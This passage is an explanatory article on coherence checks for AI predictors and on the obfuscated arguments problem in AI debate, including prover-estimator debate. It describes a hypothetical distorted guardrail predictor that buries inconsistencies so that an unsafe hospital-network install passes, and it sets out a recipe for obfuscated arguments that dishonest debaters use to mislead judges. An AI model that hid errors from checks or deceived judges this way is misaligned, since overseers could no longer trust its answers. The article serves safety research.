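# Obfuscated arguments and inconsistencies that are expensive to locate in AI predictors

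## What does it mean for a predictor's answers to be coherent, and why test it?

A predictor is a computer system that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. A tester can check its coherence without knowing the right answers, by asking several related questions and looking for probabilities that cannot all be correct. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass parliament this year, and 0.5 that a court will strike the bill down if it passes. The tester then asks for the probability that both will happen, and the predictor returns 0.5. The first two answers imply 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

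That contradiction took three questions to find. Others might show only when a tester compares a few particular answers out of many millions, and a predictor whose errors served some harmful end could have only contradictions of this kind. It is an open question whether coherence tests would still offer any protection in that case, and research on AI debate gives some reason to doubt that they would.

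Q(y | x) is the probability that the predictor returns for question y in context x. Linked queries are questions whose correct probabilities constrain one another, as the three questions about the bill do. A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. A coherence check is a single comparison of a few linked answers against a law of probability. The tester, which may be a person or a program, has a query budget, the number of questions it can ask and compare. Querying current models costs a little money. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) put 1,590 questions to each of seven language models, and the most expensive model cost about $70.

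### The laws of coherence

Three laws do most of the work. With A and B standing for any two statements, they are:

- **Complement law:** Q(A | x) + Q(not A | x) = 1.
- **Addition law:** Q(A or B | x) = Q(A | x) + Q(B | x) − Q(A and B | x). If A and B exclude each other, the last term is zero. It follows that the probabilities of mutually exclusive cases which cover every possibility must sum to 1.
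- **Chain rule:** Q(A and B | x) = Q(A | x) × Q(B | A and x). The rule extends to any number of steps, each conditional on all the steps before it.

The bill example breaks the chain rule. Li, He and Li (2026) report in *Beyond Calibration* that Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, broke the addition law. They asked it separately about three labels, exactly one of which had to apply, and its three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

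Testers build more elaborate checks out of these laws. Potash used the law of total probability, which combines the addition law with the chain rule. It gives the probability of an event by dividing the possibilities into cases, multiplying the probability of each case by the probability of the event in that case, and adding the products. One of Potash's items concerns a textile plant that may close. A newspaper, which may be careful or careless, has reported that the plant will stay open. On the evidence in the item, the correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258, so the probability that it is careless is 0.742. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The probability of closure therefore has to be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so that a model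 could not use its earlier answers to make the later ones agree.

### Why incoherent odds lose money

Philosophers and statisticians usually explain the harm in breaking these laws through betting. Treat each probability as the price at which the predictor will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In the simplest case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes both a statement and its denial to degree 0.51. The agent will pay $1.02 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out, and so loses two cents whatever happens. A bettor can also force a certain loss on the predictor in the bill example, using three bets. The bettor sells the predictor a ticket on "the bill passes and the court strikes it down" for 50 cents. The bettor then buys from the predictor a 50-cent ticket on the court striking the bill down, refundable if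 the bill never passes, and half a ticket on the bill's passage for 30 cents.

| What happens | Ticket sold on both events | Ticket bought on the court | Half ticket bought on passage | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes, court strikes it down | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Bill passes, court lets it stand | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Bill fails | +$0.50 | $0.00 | −$0.30 | +$0.20 |

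The bettor gains 20 cents in every case, the difference between the 0.5 that the predictor returned and the 0.3 that its other answers imply. Each bet is fair according to the predictor's own probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the loss comes only from holding the bets together.

The guaranteed profit also measures how incoherent a set of answers is, even if nobody places a bet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scored AI forecasters this way, using a market whose payoffs depend on the logarithms of the prices. The same gap yields a larger profit when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and yield a sure profit of about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but yield nearly six times as much. That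 seems the right emphasis for safety work, where the probabilities that matter are often small, such as the chance of a disaster.

Li and colleagues point out a more practical problem, which is that if a system acts on probabilities that break the complement law, its action can depend on whether somebody phrased the question positively or negatively.

### Incoherent answers and wrong answers

Correct probabilities all come from one distribution, so a set of answers that could not come from one distribution must contain an error. But a coherent set of answers can still be entirely wrong, because any probability distribution satisfies the laws of probability, including one that describes a world quite unlike ours. For example, answers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 for the bill would have passed the check even if the bill had no chance.

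Coherence is also distinct from calibration, which means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Because calibration is averaged over many cases, Li and colleagues note, a system can be well calibrated and still, in a single case, give a 70% probability that the evidence supports a claim and a 60% probability that it does not.

A failed check does establish a minimum amount of error. Potash compares a model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other probabilities, and the gap between the two can be no larger than the sum of their errors. A large gap therefore guarantees a large error in at least one of them. In ordinary models, the gap is also a fairly good warning sign. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), and Paleka and colleagues found that some of their checks,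 such as those on conditional probabilities, correlated with forecasting accuracy at above 0.9 across forecasters. But nobody had reason to think these models' mistakes were arranged to get past the tests, so the correlations are little evidence about a predictor whose mistakes are arranged that way.

Detecting a conflict also tells us much less than locating its source, because it shows that some answers conflict but not which one is wrong. In the bill example, arithmetic alone can't identify the wrong answer. We could remove the conflict by lowering the probability that both events happen from 0.5 to 0.3, raising the court's probability from 0.5 to 0.83, raising the bill's chance of passing from 0.6 to 1, or combining smaller changes.

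Experience with real models doesn't give a general rule for choosing between the direct and the implied answer either. Potash examined cases where the two disagreed badly. The implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Always trusting the implied answer would therefore have helped with Gemini and hurt with Claude. Finding this difference required a test in which every question had a known answer.

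### The Scientist AI predictor

Coherence tests are most attractive when there are no known correct answers to compare against. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed them for models whose decisions people can no longer verify. Forecasts about the distant future are a milder case of the same problem. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that will not resolve until 2028, but a tester can score the answers for coherence immediately.

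The "Scientist AI" depends on this kind of honesty more than most systems do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is now developing the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the intended system to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall but have no stake in where it lands. One planned use is as a guardrail, a rule that withholds an output when the predictor's own estimate of the harm that output would cause is too high.

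*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematical version. It starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world before any data come in. Conditioning that prior on a fixed dataset gives the posterior, the probabilities that correct Bayesian reasoning would assign. The posterior is the predictor's target, and the training objective reaches zero only when the predictor's probability Q(y | x) equals the posterior on every query. The training process must never reward a predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, and the predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next. If all this works as intended, the system estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own.

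In practice, a predictor's answers will differ somewhat from its target, the posterior. The gap on any one query is a deviation. The posterior is coherent by construction, so any incoherence in the predictor's answers means that at least one of them deviates. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution, and they suggest testing it with paraphrases, contradictions and entailments to see whether it understands statements as intended. The main worry is deviations that are coordinated rather than small and scattered.

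### What a distorted predictor does with its linked answers

Suppose faulty training has produced a predictor that skews some of its answers in a direction that brings about a particular outcome. The predictor serves as the guardrail for an AI agent, blocking any action to which it assigns more than a 0.1 probability of leaking patient records. The agent proposes to install a program on a hospital's network. According to the posterior, the program opens the network to intruders with probability 0.4, and if it does, the records leak with probability 0.5. The records can't leak any other way, so the correct probability of a leak is 0.2 and the guardrail should block the installation. But the predictor returns 0.05, so the installation goes ahead.

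Three things could happen to the linked answers. Each is a pattern that a trained function might have, and none requires the predictor to deliberate.

**It adjusts everything.** The predictor could lower the chance of an open network from 0.4 to 0.1, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. But that chance is linked to others, such as the chance that the program has a known flaw and the chance that the firewall would stop an intruder, so it would have to change those too. If it adjusts all of them, its answers are the coherent probabilities of a different world, one in which the program is safe, and no coherence check will catch it.

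This course is difficult because the adjustments eventually reach facts that a tester can look up, and training penalizes them along the way. Bengio and colleagues expect that a predictor that steered toward harm while keeping its answers mutually consistent would generally incur these penalties. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) similarly argues that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers. This is a plausible argument, not a measurement, and the difficulty surely varies. For example, a question about an event with few precedents may have few linked answers that anyone could verify.

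The predictor could leave the contradiction easy to find by still returning 0.4 and 0.5 while putting the chance of a leak at 0.05. A tester can expose this with three questions and one multiplication, since 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.2. Checking each harm estimate against its immediate causes will catch every distortion of this kind, and this is the best reason to run coherence tests.

**The predictor leaves the contradiction where it is hard to find.** It could adjust the answers closest to the leak, then the answers linked to those, and stop further out. Every check near the harm estimate would pass. The conflict would lie where the adjusted answers meet the unadjusted ones, perhaps dozens of steps from the harm estimate. This is a buried inconsistency, an incoherence that only a few checks among very many would reveal.

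It would require the predictor to give up less than a complete adjustment would, since most of its answers could stay at the posterior. The number of places to look also grows quickly with the number of statements. A thousand statements form 499,500 pairs, any of which might be the one that breaks the chain rule, so a tester who can make 10,000 comparisons will cover about 2% of them. There are more than 166 million groups of three. A tester could try a guided search instead of a random one, and Fluri and colleagues concluded from their experiments that finding the worst failures may require this, but the tester would need some clue about where to look.

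Researchers on AI debate have already encountered a similar problem, called an obfuscated argument. The argument is known to reach a false conclusion, but no participant can feasibly find the faulty step.

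## What is the obfuscated arguments problem?

AI debate is a proposed way to train systems that know more than the people supervising them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game between two AI debaters in front of a human judge. Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues hoped that training on this game would favor honesty, because they assumed that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

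In one of their examples, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches, the weather or the price of flights. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong and always choose their best reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two professional Go players can still learn which is probably better by watching them finish one game.

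### How a weak judge can catch a lie

Irving and colleagues showed what this could achieve in principle, using the example of counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but the judge can only add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. A debater who falsely claims 78,499 must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. The opponent points to that half, the liar has to split it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

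Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, gives a general version of this result. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions in the class P. If it is given solutions to check, it can handle the larger class NP. With two debaters playing perfectly, it can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. It does this by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question earlier copies of its opponent.

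Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the opponent has to know the correct count for every half the liar offers. An opponent who knows only that the total is wrong must guess which half to challenge. If the error lies in a single number, each guess has an even chance of picking the half that contains it, and the chance of guessing right for 20 rounds in a row is about one in a million.

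### The experiments with human debaters

The OpenAI team tested debate by having people play the AI systems. They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require careful understanding but little calculation. One problem is to predict what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one, and both understood the problem better than the judge did. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

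The first debates used free text and did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Judges recruited online were often inattentive, so the team later screened them with a short test. To find judges who would read carefully but still find the debate questions hard, the team accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

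Dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judges, and the team changed the rules in response. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, list the changes, the main ones being:

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Each side states separate claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
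| Making true claims that together give a misleading impression | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Shifting the meaning of a word between rounds | Cross-examination |
| Asking the same question again and again so that the debate never ends | A debater pays a little of its score to choose what to discuss next |
| Overstating a probability, because the more confident answer usually wins | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins |

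Cross-examination came out of debates about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase but the spill doesn't follow, and if it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could choose whichever meaning suited the latest challenge. In cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved when it made the statement, which meaning it intended. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it must either commit to one meaning or give inconsistent answers. The honest debater can then show the judge its answers.

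The team found no such remedy for arguments that were too long or confusing for either debater to follow. Barnes ran into an early case in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that, friction aside, it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to the Bernoulli principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw. Under the rules at the time, the judge would accept an argument if the opponent couldn't show what was wrong with it.

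By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that a dishonest debater could construct an argument like this, which they called an obfuscated argument, for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They report no success rate, and when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI alignment podcast, she said that they had not robustly demonstrated the effect by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a debater could get good at producing them with practice.

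### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding its two factors was far beyond what anyone could do in 2020. The debaters have to say whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs a standard test and gets the result that the number is not prime. To support the test, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma guarantees the test's result.

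The dishonest debater says that there are no such factors and also offers two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the two claims together would settle the matter. The dishonest debater picks X so that, as far as anyone can tell, the smaller factor is equally likely to be on either side of it. (Barnes and Christiano's second claim covers every number above X. That version gives the honest debater an easy first move, because the larger factor always lies above the square root. Stopping at the square root removes it.)

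The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which one. If they could always tell, they could factor RSA-2048 in roughly a thousand rounds of halving. Guessing gives them less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of ending up at the factor, so the debate will almost certainly end with the judge checking the claim that some particular number does not divide RSA-2048 and finding it true.

The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying it must contain a mistake that is too hard to find.

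Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. In that case, the failure to find a mistake would be good evidence for the proof, while the failure to find a factor would be only weak evidence for the dishonest argument. One reader asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the proof. In this example the judge probably could, because the proof is fairly short, as Barnes told Filan. The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more because the honest arguments there were long too.

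### The general recipe

To construct an obfuscated argument about an ordinary subject, the dishonest debater starts with the answer it has to defend and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the sub-claim has enough substance to help support the answer if it is false and people assume it anyway.
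3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.

The flaw is hard to locate because the sub-claim in the first step is 50% likely to be true. The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong, so either the sub-claim is false or it doesn't imply the answer. The debater would attack the sub-claim if it were very likely to be false, and the inference if the sub-claim were very likely to be true. At 50%, knowing that the answer is wrong doesn't help the debater choose between them.

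Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic, where the flaw can be traced precisely. Let F be a false statement that the debater has to defend, and let A be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

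The debater then splits each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. This produces four claims, of which exactly one is false:

| The facts | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. The debater can keep splitting claims, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random then has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims. Few judges would mistake these formulas for a normal argument about physics, so the third step of the recipe matters.

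### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

An honest argument can put the judge in nearly the same position. Suppose the conclusion is true, but the argument for it is long and an error in any of many steps would ruin it. The dishonest debater claims that the argument contains an error it can't locate. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, and the debaters disagree about whether a flaw is unlikely enough for the argument to be trustworthy. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

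Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments can have both. The first is that the argument doesn't reflect how anyone came to believe the conclusion. Honest experts often reach their conclusions by intuition, and have to construct a longer argument that they never used themselves to persuade a layperson. The second is that the argument is long and depends on every step. In one set of honest argument trees that they drew up for comparison, each tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. An honest tree for an iceberg problem had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a point where the judge could decide.

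The disagreements at the ends of the branches were also very small. In the first set, the largest was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. But small differences like these add up over a long argument. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 29%.

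Letting the honest debater say exactly what it knows doesn't help much. Another of the team's rules lets a debater make the probability of one claim depend on another, so the honest side can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance of being true if A is. This states the conflict between A and B precisely but doesn't locate the error. A tester who has found contradictory answers from a predictor could be in much the same position.

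The honest debater has one possible response, which is to convince the judge that the other side would be able to find a flaw if the argument had one. This works only if the claim is true, the debater knows it is true, and the debater can explain why. Barnes and Christiano suspect that the debater often won't be able to explain why, because the reason may be an intuition from having seen many similar problems.

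The problem can also arise without an opponent. In the comments on the post, Barnes said that it affects iterated amplification, a related method in which an AI system breaks a question into sub-questions and combines the answers. The system may be unable to answer some of the sub-questions, and it may be impossible to tell a bad breakdown from a good one without working through all of it.

### Which arguments a judge can still trust

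Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with that power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate reaches only the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur), instead of PSPACE or NEXP. In MA, Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices if they help. MA covers only arguments short enough to write out, whereas the original hope was that debaters could lead a judge through exponentially long arguments one path at a time. If there is enough computing power to check every step, there is also less reason to hold a debate, because both sides could write out their full arguments and a program could look for errors.

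This is a serious loss if much of what AI systems know is hard to spell out. Years of experience with similar problems may justify a physicist's 90% confidence in an answer. Writing an argument that justifies the same confidence in steps a layperson can check could take far longer or be impossible. An AI system that has learned useful patterns from a huge amount of data would have the same difficulty. Barnes told Filan that such a system could in theory defend a rule of thumb by stating how well it worked on each half of its training data, then on each quarter, and so on, but no efficient system would remember all that.

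Two kinds of argument remain safe. One is small enough that the debaters or the judge would find a single flaw if there was one. The other is robust, which means that it reaches a wrong conclusion only if many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on the average of 10,000 temperature readings and would be wrong only if at least 1,000 of them were wrong. If 1,000 were wrong, a judge who checked 50 readings at random would find a wrong one with a probability of about 99.5%. If the conclusion instead rested on a chain of 10,000 deductions with one wrong step, 50 random checks would find that step with a probability of 0.5%.

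An argument's robustness depends on what share of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false, so a large number of errors isn't enough. Barnes and colleagues worked through a case where the debaters can count objects exactly in small ranges but only estimate the count in large ones. A dishonest debater who overstates the total can spread the excess evenly over both halves at each split, so that neither half looks worse. The honest debater has to choose a half at random, and each choice leaves behind about half of the remaining errors. After ten rounds, a thousand errors will be down to about one. If the argument goes much deeper than that, the debate will probably end on a correct step.

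Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. They don't estimate how many, and the number must vary widely by field. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that the judge has no other way to recognize a suspicious argument, an assumption several readers questioned.

### Objections and replies

John Schulman, in a comment in *All of John Schulman's Comments + Replies*, suggested that both debaters write out a detailed argument before the debate. The honest debater could then quote any passage that lacked support, and the opponent would have to produce the supporting sentences. Barnes agreed that this works and said she would expect to run debates in roughly this way in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write down in full, which limits it to problems in the complexity class MA.

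Another reader proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could make the case. In mechanics, an expert may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will be clean, without being able to give a reason that would persuade a judge. She told Filan that she might be suspicious of an argument about mechanics that avoided energy, since energy arguments are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looked like. Her reply is persuasive for judges who know nothing of the subject, but weaker for judges with some expertise, whom the experiments deliberately left out.

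Barnes herself raised the most promising objection. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which is easy with prime factors. In a later comment in *All of Beth Barnes's Comments + Replies*, she suggested that this may often be hard in other subjects, and that we may be able to know when it is. If so, researchers could work out where obfuscated arguments are possible and trust debate elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving replied that weak versions of the problem are probably common. In any search for the best option, for example, a debater may offer the best one it has found while knowing that more work would turn up something better. The judge can often deal with these cases by giving the opponent more computing time and seeing whether the answer changes. That doesn't work for prime factors, because an unfinished search for a factor yields no partial answer.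 Irving thought somebody would need to prove that cases like this occur only in problems with extra structure that a protocol could exploit.

Nobody has proved this in general. In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for a safety argument based on debate. A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a protocol designed to provide one.

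## Have newer debate protocols solved the problem?

Newer debate protocols have only partly solved the problem. They can stop a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, but some honest arguments also lose under their rules. Experiments with AI debaters so far give little evidence about how well this protection works in practice.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscated arguments by making one debater write out every step in advance. The opponent then names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

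A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system has to find the studies, discard those with clear flaws, and combine the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgment, so checking a review of 500 studies directly would take at least 500 human judgments. In the debate, the system writes down its verdict on every study. If the opponent disputes the verdict on study 212, a person needs to read only that study.

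If solving the problem and showing the work takes T steps, the honest debater can win in O(T log T) steps, which is only slightly more than T. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. Both results hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Since people sometimes disagree, another version has the debater state, at each step, the probability that a person would say yes. The judge can test a disputed probability by asking several people.

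An obfuscated argument fails here because every claim is already spelled out and the honest debater has time to check each one. A debater who claimed that RSA-2048 has no prime factors would have to write out checks of more than 10³⁰⁰ candidates.

The drawback is that the whole argument has to be short enough to write down, which is the limit Barnes and Christiano had reached in 2020. They pointed out in their post that if an AI system relies on rules of thumb from its training data, an argument people could check might be about as long as the data.

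Writing the argument in the AI system's own terms and expanding only the disputed steps shortens the debate, but it makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps, while a debate that expands one disputed step covers only about 2,000. But if one of the original steps is wrong and neither debater can tell which, the opponent has to expand them all.

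The post considers a way to expose a debater who claims to know more than it does. In the prime-factor example, the opponent could multiply two primes it chose and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the product's factors. The opponent knows the right answer, so it can catch a false one. But the opponent must be able to create problems with known solutions that the debater can't distinguish from the real problem. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, even creating one puzzle together with its solution is hard. A reader asked what would happen if the debater answered "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the debater only if the two problems were similarly difficult, and that nobody knew how to state that condition in a useful form.

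### How prover-estimator debate works

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025 no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities. A debate has these steps:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes.
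2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits its claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on whether the earlier sub-claims are true.
4. The judge compares the probability that these new estimates imply for the whole claim with the estimator's earlier probability for it. The prover gains points if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
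5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that sub-claim. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the current claim is true.

The prover's average score for a round is w × D × (v − p), where the weight w increases each round. p is the estimator's earlier probability, and v is the probability implied by its new estimates. In the last round, v is instead the judge's verdict, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. D is +1 if the prover labeled p "too low", −1 if "too high", and 0 if "about right". The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

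The prover also receives a small reward at the start, in proportion to the probability that the estimator gives to the prover's answer.

### One round with numbers

Suppose the prover claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime, although a quick test has shown that it isn't. The prover divides the range up to the number's square root into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims that each contains no prime factor. Nine of these sub-claims are true, but neither debater can tell which is false.

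In the older recursive debates, the honest opponent would have to name the false sub-claim and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Here the estimator gives each of the ten sub-claims a probability of 0.9 and specifies that exactly one is false. Together these imply a probability of 0 for the whole claim, which matches the estimator's direct estimate, so the prover gains nothing by comparing the two.

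The prover then picks the fourth interval, and we can suppose that the judge is able to search it. Leaving out the round's weight, the prover's possible scores are:

| Prover's view of the 0.9 | No factor there (90% likely) | Factor there (10% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prover averages zero whatever it says, unless it knows where the factor is. It could then do better by choosing the interval that contains the factor and calling 0.9 too high, but this would show the judge the flaw in its own argument. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover gets nothing for its false claim. It also gets none of the starting reward, because the estimator gave its answer a probability of 0. It would have received the full starting reward if it had said the number was not prime.

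If the judge can't search the interval, the prover can split it into ten more. But the estimator then gives each new sub-claim a probability of 0.99, so the prover still has nothing to exploit.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem has two parts. Let n be the length of the question, V the prover's total score, and ε a small number that sets how much error the protocol tolerates.

- **Completeness:** An honest prover can guarantee an average score of E[V] ≥ (1 − ε)/n, whatever the estimator does. This requires that the prover know the answers to its own sub-claims and that its argument be stable, a condition explained below.
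- **Soundness:** For every strategy the prover might use, some estimator can hold its average score to E[V] ≤ P(the prover's answer is correct)/n + η. The extra term η shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power.

With ε = 0.01, an honest prover is guaranteed a score of at least 0.99/n. A prover that answers 30% of questions wrong can be limited to 0.7/n plus η, so it would gain by becoming honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, once neither side can improve its score by much, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 4ε, or 96% in this example. This result assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then responds. The researchers suggest updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover during training.

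Completeness relies on the rising weights. Suppose a dishonest estimator gives a true claim a low probability. The honest prover keeps choosing the sub-claim with the largest error until the estimator either gives nearly correct probabilities, which contradict its earlier ones, or faces the judge's verdict in the last round. The prover may have lost points before then, so each round counts for much more than the one before, and one late success outweighs all the earlier losses. With the theorem's settings, each round's weight is 8/ε times the previous one's, or 800 times when ε is 0.01.

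For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to show that a good estimator exists even when the sub-claims are too hard for anyone to answer. Their proof constructs one by repeatedly playing the prover against it:

1. Start with an estimator that considers every combination of true and false sub-claims equally likely.
2. Look for a test, built from the prover's own strategy, that can tell the estimator's answers from the truth by a margin of at least δ, averaged over many questions.
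3. If there is one, adjust the estimator's probabilities to reduce that margin.
4. Repeat until no such test remains.

For example, if the prover can tell that the estimator is usually too confident about sub-claims involving friction, the adjustment lowers those probabilities. For q sub-claims, the process stops after at most about 2^q/δ² adjustments. The finished estimator may still be wrong about many sub-claims, but the prover can't gain from its errors on average. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a program whose logic is all in one giant function. The reviewer can say that the program is probably full of bugs without being able to find them.

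Nobody can run this construction, because its second step compares the estimator's answers with the truth. It proves that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way. The bound on the estimator's size is also far too large to be practical. It grows with 4^q, and the number of sub-claims the theorem requires grows quickly too. If ε is 0.1 and the full argument has about n² steps, q is on the order of 12,800 before constant factors, and 4^q has more than 7,000 digits. This is only an upper bound, so a much smaller estimator might be good enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

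The guarantee also depends on the two debaters having similar knowledge. A reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two are the same or similar models, and that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against.

### Why some honest arguments lose

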